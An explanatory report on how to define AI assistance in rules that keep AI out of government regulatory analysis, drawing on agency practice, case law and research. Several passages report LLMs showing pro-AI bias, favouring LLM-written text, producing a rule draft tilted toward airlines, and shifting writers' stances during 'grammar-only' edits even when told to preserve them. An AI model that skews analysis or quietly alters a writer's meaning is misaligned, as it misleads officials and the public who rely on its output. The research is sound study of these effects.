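# Defining AI assistance in rules that keep AI out of regulatory analysis

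## What regulatory analysis is and what an AI exclusion rule would bar

Regulatory analysis is the work of finding facts, weighing options, estimating effects and giving reasons for a proposed rule. Lawyers, economists, engineers and scientists do this work, mostly inside government agencies and partly under contract to them. They have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) for some of it. Some people propose that they stop, especially when the proposed rule would regulate AI, because the tool might then help write the rules that govern the company that sells it.

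An exclusion rule bars AI assistance from a defined piece of work. Hardly anyone would dispute that "AI assistance" includes asking a chatbot to write the cost estimate. But an analyst also uses a word processor that corrects her spelling, a database that ranks its search results, and a hearing transcript that software produced from a recording. Any of this software may now contain AI. Anyone who drafts an exclusion rule has to decide which of these uses it covers, and anyone who judges the rule has to work out what the drafter decided.

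### One rule from start to finish

A hypothetical agency is considering a rule that would require developers of large AI models to report serious incidents within three days. This example follows American procedure because most published material on AI in rulemaking comes from the United States.

The staff first collect incident reports, academic studies and the laws of other countries, and read the statute to see what Congress has allowed the agency to do. Then they compare options: three days or thirty, all developers or only the largest, a legal duty or a voluntary scheme. For each serious option, an economist estimates the costs (staff hours, legal fees, software) and the benefits (the harm that an earlier warning would prevent). Some benefits are hard to quantify, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give them. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a May 2026 memo for the consumer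 group Public Citizen, Skerry counts valuing such benefits among the moral judgements that go into a rule.

The agency gives its reasons in a preamble, which it publishes with the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs federal rulemaking, the agency publishes its proposal and the important facts behind it, and members of the public may comment. Staff then read the comments, which may number in the thousands, identify and answer the significant ones, and change the rule where a comment has revealed a problem. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to significant comments or cannot show reasoned decision-making, which means roughly a logical connection between the evidence, the reasoning and the result.

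Much of regulatory analysis produces no text. An analyst who reads 400 comments and sets 380 aside has shaped the regulation without writing anything. An exclusion rule that covers only "writing" or "documents" would let her give that job to an AI.

### Where agencies already use AI

Most of the current interest is in large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and produce text by predicting what comes next. They are a type of generative AI, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* defines as AI that can create new content such as text, images, audio or code. Other models, such as spam filters, only sort, score or rank existing material.

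The US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, has the most ambitious plan for drafting with AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the department intended to write regulations with its own version of Gemini. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter entered a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, although another staff member remembered that it lacked the actual regulatory text. The department's general counsel told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted the whole process, from an idea to a draft ready for White House review, to take 30 days. A staff member briefed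 on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which had not yet been published.

The percentages are a presenter's promotional claims as one listener remembered them, and they don't seem to be based on any measurement. The department's written policy is more cautious. It tells staff to "use AI when appropriate" and requires a qualified employee to review and validate the results whenever AI contributes to a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

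The Treasury has also reported having a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents, as Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Researchers have proposed a system for the Defense Department that would help procurement staff turn a new defence statute into draft changes to the procurement rules. LLMs would update the rule language and summarise the comments.

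Sorting public comments is an older use of AI. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them out and sort the clippings into categories. Software now does this quickly and, in his view, rather effectively, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. One CDC tool, described in the agency's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, helps staff group comments by subject, and staff still review every comment by hand afterwards. A later CDC project uses generative AI to detect each comment's stance. The CDC's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* explains that the agency made the change because a classifier that staff have trained on the arguments about one rule may not work on the next,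 while a generative model can be used on different rules. In its own entry, the CDC places this work within "regulatory analysis".

The CDC and the Transportation Department were using or testing AI tools to analyse public comments in August 2026, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report. The CDC tool judges whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Transportation Department's plans describe "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for categorising comments and detecting their sentiment. Under an earlier department plan, reported by FedScoop, an OpenAI chatbot was to judge comments' relevance, write synopses, catalogue comments and find duplicates.

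Staff may not be able to check this kind of sorting properly. Ascher points out that an agency might have to reread the whole record to validate an LLM's summary of the comments, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. He suggests trying the model on past rulemakings, or comparing its summary with a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant. Either test would give an idea of the model's typical quality, but not of what it missed in the current rulemaking.

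The examples from the evidence stage are more mixed. Skerry cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 2016 used AI to search reports of adverse drug events for relationships that nobody had noticed. That kind of pattern-finding has little in common with a chatbot. SweetREX is closer to decision-making. Associates of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to help cut existing regulations. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, officials at HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treated the AI's recommendations as presumptively correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify themselves in writing. "Assistance" does not describe that arrangement well. For cost-benefit analysis, Skerry reports only what proponents think AI could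 do and names no agency that relies on it.

The smallest uses of AI matter as much for a definition as the largest. The CDC lists a chatbot that recommends edits to text the user supplies, such as a draft email, in the same public inventory as its comment tools. Help with editing therefore already counts as a use of AI in official US records.

Congress requires agencies to publish these inventories, but they are probably an incomplete guide. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, doubts that the Administrative Procedure Act, as courts now read it, would require an agency to disclose every use of AI in a particular rulemaking. Much of what the public knows about the Gemini plan came from meeting notes and from staff who spoke anonymously.

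### Partial exclusions, and the missing full one

Ireland has the best-documented government rules that take the opposite approach. The Irish Times collected ministers' answers to an opposition member's questions about AI, and the answers differ a good deal between departments.

| Irish department | What staff may not do with AI | What staff may do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Draw up policy documents, speeches, parliamentary answers, press releases or other official documents | Not stated |
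| Foreign Affairs | Generate policy documents, speeches, parliamentary answers, press releases or other published documents | Not stated |
| Health | Directly create official documents | Use generative AI for official work after a risk assessment and an approved business case |
| Finance | Generate official content, such as memos for Government and ministerial speeches | Use it as an aid |
| Public Expenditure | Generate material for inclusion in memoranda, parliamentary answers or speeches | Carry out initial background research |
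| Transport | Draft answers to parliamentary questions or public representations | Produce first drafts of some official documents, which staff then review, edit and approve |
| Enterprise | No specific task named | Carry out research, create initial drafts, support decisions |

Whether a use of AI breaks a department's rule depends largely on the rule's verbs. Suppose an official pastes two hundred public submissions into a chatbot, reads the summary, and writes the policy paper in her own words. At Foreign Affairs she has probably followed the rule, since no AI tool generated the document. At Agriculture she has probably broken it, because AI played a part in drawing up the paper, although a lenient reader could take "drawing up" to mean only the writing. At Public Expenditure the summary looks like background research, so she has followed the rule as long as none of the summary ends up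 in the memorandum. None of the ministers' answers, as the newspaper reported them, defines AI, so it is unclear whether using a word processor's grammar checker would break Agriculture's ban.

The Agriculture rule is the closest known thing to a government ban on AI in regulatory analysis, but it covers only documents, not the evidence gathering and estimation that come before them.

No government appears to bar AI from regulatory analysis outright. That is fairly safe to say of bills in the US Congress, but less so of other countries, where a ministry's internal circular could easily go unnoticed. The American bills on AI in rulemaking mostly promote it. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* describes a 2026 House bill under which the White House budget office would run a yearly AI review of existing regulations and the agencies would decide what to do about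 the results. Another bill, H.R. 67, would add AI to the tools agencies use to assess mass comments. The American Institute of Physics tracks one bill that would prohibit "certain" AI models across the federal government, the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, which a senator introduced on 21 July. The prohibition would apply to all federal work and does not single out regulatory analysis. Even Public Citizen, which opposes agency use of AI at every stage of rulemaking, does not draft a ban; Skerry's recommendations are for disclosure, testing and human verification.

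Most of the evidence about how exclusion rules work therefore has to come from other fields that already have them, such as peer review, literary awards and universities, and from state agencies' rules for their own staff. This evidence transfers imperfectly because a literary jury looks at one author's finished text, while many people work on a regulatory analysis over months and much of their work leaves no text to inspect. But all these fields share the problem of defining AI assistance. The US federal judiciary has been trying to write rules for AI in litigation, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists how to define AI among the reasons officials are close to shelving the project.

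### Everyday tools and the two ways to get a definition wrong

Six ordinary tools make it hard to define AI assistance, and the analyst working on the incident-reporting rule might use all of them in a day.

- A spell-checker marks or corrects the misspelt words in her draft.
- Autocomplete offers the next word or phrase while she types.
- Search ranking puts the studies and statutes she looks for in an order, and she may never reach the second page.
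- Machine translation gives her an English version of a Korean regulator's report.
- Transcription software turns the recording of a public hearing into text.
- A summarisation tool shortens a long study, or several thousand comments, to a page.

Drafters have three main ways to separate barred tools of this kind from permitted ones. A model-type definition depends on the technology inside the tool, for instance whether it contains an LLM. A function-based definition depends on the task the tool performs, such as translating a source or proposing an argument. A contribution-based definition depends on how much of the result the tool produced or changed, so it could permit a corrected comma but bar a rewritten paragraph, even when the same program made both changes.

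Any of these can fail by permitting too much. Suppose the exclusion rule bars "generative AI" from the review of comments, and the agency receives 20,000 comments. An analyst uses a topic model to group them by subject, then reads only the groups that look important. The wording permits this because the topic model writes no prose. If the drafters wanted a person to read what the public sent in, they have left a loophole, which is a use they meant to stop but their wording allows.

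A rule can also be too broad and bar harmless uses. Drafters worried about the topic model might borrow the broad definition in the U.S. Department of Transportation policy, which comes from a federal statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. On a plain reading, this includes a spell-checker, because it recommends corrections. An analyst who accepts a correction would then have used AI, as would nearly everyone else in the office, though a lawyer could argue that the definition's further conditions exclude spell-checkers.

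Both verdicts depend on the drafters' purpose as well as the wording. If the drafters only wanted to keep machine-written prose out of the preamble, the topic model is not a loophole.

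## Deciding what the rule is meant to prevent

People want to keep AI out of regulatory analysis for at least four reasons. Some don't want AI systems, or the companies that make them, to influence the rules that will govern AI. Some think that an official who has to answer for a rule should have done the reasoning behind it. Others worry that AI makes mistakes, or that unpublished drafts and companies' secrets will end up on an outside firm's servers. Each purpose calls for its own definition of AI assistance. For the incident-reporting rule, the four might look like this:

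| Purpose | What the definition should depend on | A use it should bar | A use it can permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from AI and its makers | Whether an AI model could change what the analysis says | An LLM picks out the comments that matter | A spell-checker compares words with a fixed list |
| Accountable reasoning | Whether the tool supplies a judgement or a reason | A chatbot explains why three days is better than thirty | Software translates a report, which the official then weighs |
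| Accuracy | How often the tool is wrong, and whether staff would notice | An LLM summarises comments that nobody will read | An LLM looks for arithmetic mistakes in a finished cost estimate |
| Confidentiality | Where the text goes and who can read it | An analyst pastes the unpublished draft into a public chatbot | She gives the same draft to a model on the agency's own computers |

### Independence from AI and its makers

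An agency probably wouldn't ask an AI company's employee to draft the incident-reporting rule, even without proof that the employee was biased. It could exclude the company's model on the same grounds, without evidence that the model favours anyone. The comparison is imperfect because a model doesn't earn a salary from the company, but the company controls the model's training and can change the model at any time. Drafters will still want to know whether models favour AI in practice, because the answer affects how many tools the definition has to cover.

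In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 LLMs, including mid-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They began with 100 requests for the five best options in investment, study, careers and startups. AI appeared in about 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did, with an average position of 1.23. The share ranged from about 41% of the investment lists to nearly all of the study and startup lists. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows what the right share would be. All their prompts asked for the current "top", "best" or "most promising" options, and they cite other work in which such wording produced more recommendations of AI.

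Their salary experiment has a proper yardstick. The researchers took 2,004 job records from US Department of Labor files. Half were for AI jobs, and the other half were for jobs that matched them on occupation, state, industry, year, full-time status and wage level. Each model estimated the annual pay, and the researchers calculated the percentage error:

100 × (estimated pay − recorded pay) ÷ recorded pay

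On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. In a follow-up with 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers changed only the job title. The AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid 2.7% more.

In a third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for neighbouring computing programmes, which suggests that general enthusiasm for technology doesn't fully explain the effect. This figure is less certain than the salary result. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 46%, and in separate analyses of each year, the difference was statistically significant only in 2024.

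LLMs also seem to favour text that LLMs wrote. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between a human's and a model's description of the same item. The later, published version used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 films, and the five models that wrote descriptions also did the choosing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the public data. GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, but human judges chose them only 36% of the time.

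Agencies might run into this when they sort comments. If many people write their comments with a chatbot's help, an LLM that selects the "significant" comments could pick theirs more often for reasons unrelated to their arguments. This is an extrapolation from product descriptions and would need testing on real comments.

The order of the options had a large effect too. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 chose whichever product description came first about 75% of the time, and one version of Meta's Llama model did so 83% of the time. The published experiment showed every pair in both orders, which cancels out much of this effect, but an analyst who asks only once can't cancel it out that way.

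If each model favoured its own text, that would matter for a definition, because the agency could avoid the problem by choosing a different vendor. Żatuchin tested for this with a five-by-five grid for each type of item, pairing each model that wrote the text with each model that chose. The own-model premium is the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. For products this was 78.8% minus 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points. Across all three types of item it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be noise. The design would very probably have detected a premium of five points, but it couldn't rule out one of two or three.

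The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The other research Żatuchin reviews is mixed. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. Awuni and colleagues found that models favoured text from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

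None of these experiments tested regulatory analysis, such as comparing options for regulating AI or weighing a comment from the company that built the model. A model could recommend AI as an investment and still recommend strict rules for it. The salary result is the most relevant, because an economist estimating the cost of the incident-reporting rule needs to know what AI engineers earn. A model that overestimates their pay would make the rule look too expensive, which would suit the companies. But a model that overrates the importance of AI might also exaggerate the harm that early warnings prevent, and therefore the rule's benefits. In the salary experiment, the researchers also gave the models no search tools and turned their step-by-step reasoning off or down where possible, whereas an economist would normally look up the wage data.

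Even so, the evidence is useful to a drafter. All 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries, and all five models in the text experiment chose AI-written product descriptions more often than people did. Barring only the regulated companies' products would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but probably neither of these tendencies. It would also cover too much, since some companies that sell AI also sell word processors and email. To protect independence, the definition therefore has to cover any AI model that could change the content of the analysis, whoever made it. That includes models that translate or rank the evidence, because they affect what the analyst sees. But the definition need only apply to the analysis of rules about AI, since protecting independence in this sense gives no reason to keep an LLM out of the analysis of a rule on gas pipelines.

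### Making sure that an accountable official did the reasoning

American law already requires something close to this through the duty of reasoned decision-making. Courts can reject a decision if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. They judge the agency on the reasons it had at the time, and its lawyers can't supply better ones later. The Supreme Court added in 2019 that the reasons must be genuine, so that courts and the public can examine them.

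This duty applies whatever software the staff used. An official could presumably read an LLM's argument, check it against the evidence and adopt it as her own. If she adopts it without checking, the only reason she can honestly give for adopting it is that the LLM produced it.

Something like this happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that gives grants for history, literature and similar subjects. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled for them in May 2026. The following account comes from McMahon's (2026) opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

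NEH staff had rated the grants for any connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team behind SweetREX, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, took grants that NEH staff had marked as having no such connection, pasted the short description of each into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters total. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

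Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT classified a scholarly edition of Roman laws as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It classified a whaling museum's new exhibit as DEI because the museum wanted to make the experience "inclusive". Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that listed grants for cancellation, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. He objected to some of the cancellations, but the DOGE staff overruled him and sent the termination letters with his name at the bottom.

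In court, the government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI, so any discrimination came from the tool. McMahon rejected this, writing, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." The staff had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't point to any case in which he had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant.

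The ruling is a limited guide to rulemaking because it concerns grants, comes from a trial court, and didn't rest on the duty of reasoned decision-making. McMahon ruled against the government because it had violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The duty of reasoned decision-making came up earlier in the case, when the government handed over 27 documents as its full record. None of them mentioned ChatGPT, and its use appeared in the record only after the court ordered the government to produce more.

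The facts are still a good test for a definition. ChatGPT's answers were each very short, so they would have counted as trivial under a definition that measures contribution by word count, although they helped decide which grants to cancel. A rule that only requires an official's signature would also have failed, because McDonald's name was on the letters. Before he turned to ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This method needed no AI and was no better reasoned than using ChatGPT.

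For this purpose, the definition should depend on the tool's task. It should cover software that decides which evidence counts, chooses between options, or supplies the reasons for a choice, even if it produces little text. The rule can permit a tool that corrects spelling or translates a document, as long as the official weighs the evidence and options herself. An exclusion rule can't guarantee that she will weigh them well, and it can't stop a person from using a crude keyword list.

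### Avoiding errors, and what a ban would cost

If the rule is meant to ensure accuracy, a blanket ban is hard to defend, because people make mistakes too. An analyst who has already read thousands of public comments may well miss something that software would have caught. A rule meant to prevent errors should bar tools that make the analysis less accurate and permit those that improve it, which requires some evidence about each tool.

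Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, provides some for drafting. He took a rule on airline baggage fees from the Transportation Department, which now plans to draft rules with Gemini. He gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, the department's proposal and all the substantive comments, and told it to draft the final rule. Then he compared the draft with the rule that the department had really issued. One of the main issues was how late a bag could be before the airline owed a refund:

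| Version | Domestic flights | International flights |
|---|---|---|
| Department's proposal | 12 hours | 25 hours |
| Department's final rule | 12 hours | 15 hours for flights under 12 hours long, 30 hours for longer ones |
| Claude's draft from all comments | 18 hours | 30 hours |
| Claude's draft from four selected comments | 12 hours | 15 hours |

The draft looked like a final rule but read more like a short summary of one. It gave thin answers to some comments and ignored others, and Raso concluded that it wouldn't have saved the department's staff much time. Every important change Claude made to the proposal favoured the airlines. For example, Claude started the clock when the passenger filed a report about the missing bag, whereas the department started it when the flight arrived.

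Raso suspected that the number of comments from each side had influenced the model. Airlines had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments, and consumer groups had sent four. He tried again with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from travellers' advocates, and the new draft came closer to the department's rule. Agencies should respond to the strength of an argument, not to how many people make it. If the number of comments influences a model, a company could sway the draft by organising a mass comment campaign.

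The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't prove it. Removing 25 comments also removes any arguments and details that only they contained, and LLMs can give different answers to the same request. The test covered one rule and one model, which several newer generations have since replaced. The department's final rule is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since a different department might reasonably have given the airlines more time.

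The summaries were more promising. Raso found that Claude's summaries generally captured the comments' major points, though a person would still have to review them. He thought they could save staff a lot of time and make them less likely to overlook a point, especially when a rule attracts thousands of comments. This is an informed opinion, since he didn't time anyone and used only 29 comments.

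Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, sees a wider role for LLMs. He treats the NEH case as an example of what not to do, but he doesn't want agencies to give up LLMs. He suggests that LLMs could review the literature on a subject, set out competing views, find weaknesses in a draft rule, and even draft legal and policy analyses, as long as accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. Where checking isn't practical, he thinks an LLM may be the wrong tool.

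An agency under a broad exclusion rule loses all of these benefits. If the economist on the incident-reporting rule spends three weeks sorting comments by hand, she has three fewer weeks for the cost estimate. If nobody may check the finished estimate with an LLM, a misplaced decimal point may survive until a company's lawyers find it. Meanwhile, the companies can use any AI they like to write their comments. Supporters of exclusion can reply that independence is worth some delay, and they may be right about rules on AI. But drafters should weigh the delay and the missed errors when deciding how broad to make the definition, because every harmless or useful tool they include adds to them.

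### Keeping unpublished material confidential

Agencies hold material they can't show to outsiders. For the incident-reporting rule, this might include a company's private account of a security failure or an early draft that could move share prices. An analyst who pastes either into a public chatbot sends it to another firm, which may store it.

The confidentiality risk comes mainly from sending a document outside the agency. An online file converter or a shared folder with the wrong settings could expose the same document without AI. An LLM running on the agency's own computers, with no outside connection, doesn't send the text anywhere. A definition meant to protect confidentiality should therefore depend on where the text goes, who can read it there and how long they keep it. Most agencies presumably have rules on this already. If those rules cover AI tools, the exclusion rule doesn't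 need to address confidentiality.

### Where the purposes conflict

Suppose the analyst uses a translation model that runs on her own laptop to read a confidential report a Korean regulator has shared with her agency. Nobody outside the agency sees the report, so it stays confidential. But an AI company trained the model, and the analyst relies on the model's English wording for every claim about AI companies' duties. If the model has translated "must report" as "should report", she may never know. On a strict view of independence, the agency should have hired a human translator.

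A web search can have the opposite result. She searches for the name of a firm from a confidential incident report and the exact title of a public court filing. The search engine finds the filing and she reads it herself. AI has had little chance to influence her analysis, because she knew which document she wanted. But the search company now has a record that someone at the agency is looking into that firm.

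Accuracy conflicts with the others as well. Suppose the staff finish their analysis without AI and then use an LLM on the agency's own computers to look for mistakes. This would probably make the analysis more accurate, and the staff would still have done the original reasoning. But they will naturally spend their time on the weaknesses the model points out. If it finds five problems with the case for a three-day deadline and none with the case for a thirty-day one, it has influenced a rule about AI.

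The more practical way to handle these conflicts is to state the rule's main purpose, write the definition for that purpose, and deal with the other three in separate clauses. A single definition covering all four would bar too much or too little. If failing any one of the four tests bars a tool, the laptop translator, the web search and the error check all count as AI assistance, and the analyst loses most of her software. If a tool is barred only when it fails all four, nearly every tool is allowed. When the regulation being analyzed is about AI, the main purpose will probably be independence, which needs a wide definition but only for a small number of regulations. An agency that mostly cares about accountable reasoning can apply a narrower definition to all its work.

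## Spell-checkers, grammar checkers and autocomplete

A modern word processor may contain a word list, a grammar model and an LLM, and the LLM can change far more of an analysis than the word list can. Spell-checkers, grammar checkers and autocomplete still seem like the safest tools to permit, because they all work on the analyst's own words. Some literary awards and conferences exempt spell-checkers from their AI rules by name.

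### How a spell-checker picks a word

A traditional spell-checker compares each word with a list and marks any word that isn't on it. It then looks for listed words with a similar spelling. Programmers measure similarity by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. A change can add, remove or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring ones. Most misspellings are close to the right word. Of the 468 errors in the National Library of Medicine's *Candidate Generators*, 68% were one change away and 91% were within two.

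Often several words are equally close, so the program has to rank them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a textbook chapter, work through the misspelling "acress". For each candidate, the program multiplies the probability of the slip by the probability of the word:

score = P("acress" | word) × P(word)

The first number comes from lists of errors that people have made, and the second from counting words in a large collection of text (here, 404 million words of American English). The leading candidates are:

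| Candidate | The slip | P(slip) | P(word) | Score × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | typed "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | left out the "t" | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | added an "s" (possible in two places) | 0.0000321 or 0.0000342 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 for each place |
| access | typed "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

"Across" scores slightly higher, but the writer meant "actress" in the phrase "versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". A better program also counts which words follow each other. In Jurafsky and Martin's figures, "whose" is more than 150 times as likely after "actress" as after "across", so this program chooses "actress". Researchers were using this general method by the early 1990s. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook calls the word counts a "language model", so an exclusion rule that bars "language models"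 without saying "large" could cover a very old spell-checker.

A word list can't catch a misspelling that is also a word, such as "there days" for "three days". According to studies that Jurafsky and Martin cite, these make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. To find them, a program has to treat every word as a possible mistake, and it may then replace a correct but rare word with a common one. This is a risk in regulatory analysis, which is full of company names and unusual legal terms. Better programs reduce the risk by making a change only when the alternative is much more likely.

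Even simple spelling correction can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose the analyst types "the duty will noq apply to small developers". "Now" and "not" are both one edit away, and "not" is the more common word, but she probably meant "now" because "q" is next to "w" on the keyboard. She can pick the right word if the checker lists both, but if it replaces the word automatically, the draft may say the opposite of what she meant. That would be a serious mistake, but the software wouldn't have influenced her judgement, because she had already decided whom the duty should cover.

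### From correcting a sentence to rewriting it

A neural grammar corrector learns from many pairs of sentences, one with mistakes and one without. Some correctors process the whole sentence and label each word to keep, delete or replace, while others process it and write out a corrected version. Both kinds make the changes that were most common in similar examples, which may not match what the writer meant. "The developer report incidents within three days" could become "the developer reports", "the developers report" or "the developer must report". All three are grammatical, but only the last clearly creates a duty.

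When an analyst asks an LLM to fix her grammar, it generates a new passage from her text and instruction, a word or part of a word at a time. It usually repeats most of what she wrote, because her own words are the most likely to come next, but nothing in this process limits its changes to correcting mistakes.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how far these changes go. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions ranging from making general revisions to correcting only the grammar.

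One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Anthropic's model, asked to edit only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and it removed the "perhaps". The essay still said America wasn't ready, but the reason it gave now supported the opposite conclusion. The same error in the sentence that compares the costs and benefits of the incident-reporting rule could ruin the analysis.

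The expert comments make the result harder to interpret because they also dealt with claims and evidence, and a model's edits may have been responses to them. However, the changes in emotional language were larger in some revisions that the researchers ran without comments. When asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students' own revisions typically changed such figures by less than 5%. The evidence that edits changed the conclusions is weaker, since it comes from reading examples. The researchers' main measure of meaning turns each essay into a set of numbers, which a change in style might also affect.

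*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about content. Across more than 880,000 texts, it found that LLMs kept the core content when they polished or rewrote a text, although the writing became more uniform. The less reassuring finding could also be true, because a rewrite can keep the main point and still drop a "perhaps". In a cost estimate, that word may be part of the finding.

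Readers notice a difference in confidence between paragraphs written with and without AI help. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. The writer could edit this version until it reflected her opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which AI had helped to write.

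On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 4.8 when it rewrote the full paragraph. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those near the top. An economist who writes that the benefits "might" exceed the costs probably chose that word deliberately.

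The writers did little to prevent this. They edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues added warnings, including one that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI version. In another follow-up, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either.

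These results are about how readers see writers, and a clearer paragraph may deserve some of the extra confidence. To study the positions themselves, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked models from several companies to improve social media posts on disputed subjects. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* explains that the models shifted the posts' positions even when the researchers told them to preserve the meaning. Different models tended to shift them in similar directions, for instance towards gun control and away from the death penalty.

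### How autocomplete moves from words to arguments

The simplest autocomplete finishes a word. When the analyst types "regu", the program finds the words that begin with those letters and offers the most common one. She probably had "regulation" in mind already, so the program only saves her some typing.

A program can predict the next word by counting which words usually follow the last two or three. After "notice of proposed", the most likely word is "rulemaking". An LLM makes the same kind of prediction but can use several pages of earlier text, so its suggestion may fit the argument as well as the grammar. The same LLM can finish a phrase or draft a whole page by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text.

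Older systems usually suggested one to three words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers avoided longer suggestions because reading one could take longer than typing the text. As models improved, designers also began using suggestions to provide ideas.

Software goes from correcting text to suggesting content when the analyst hasn't yet decided what to say. If she misspells a word or makes a verb disagree with its subject, she can compare the correction with what she meant. But if she types "the cost to small developers would be" and pauses, the software might offer "minimal". That one word is an economic finding, and she may not have finished the estimate.

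### What runs in common word processors

Many of these tools are embedded features, meaning AI functions built into ordinary software. For example, Smart Compose in Google Docs suggests text as the user types. According to Google's *Turn Smart Compose on or off for users*, it uses machine learning, is on by default in Docs, Slides, Sheets and Drawings, and may suggest things that are factually wrong. An organisation's administrator can turn it off. "Machine learning" includes both small statistical models and LLMs, so a drafter can't tell from that term whether Smart Compose is generative AI.

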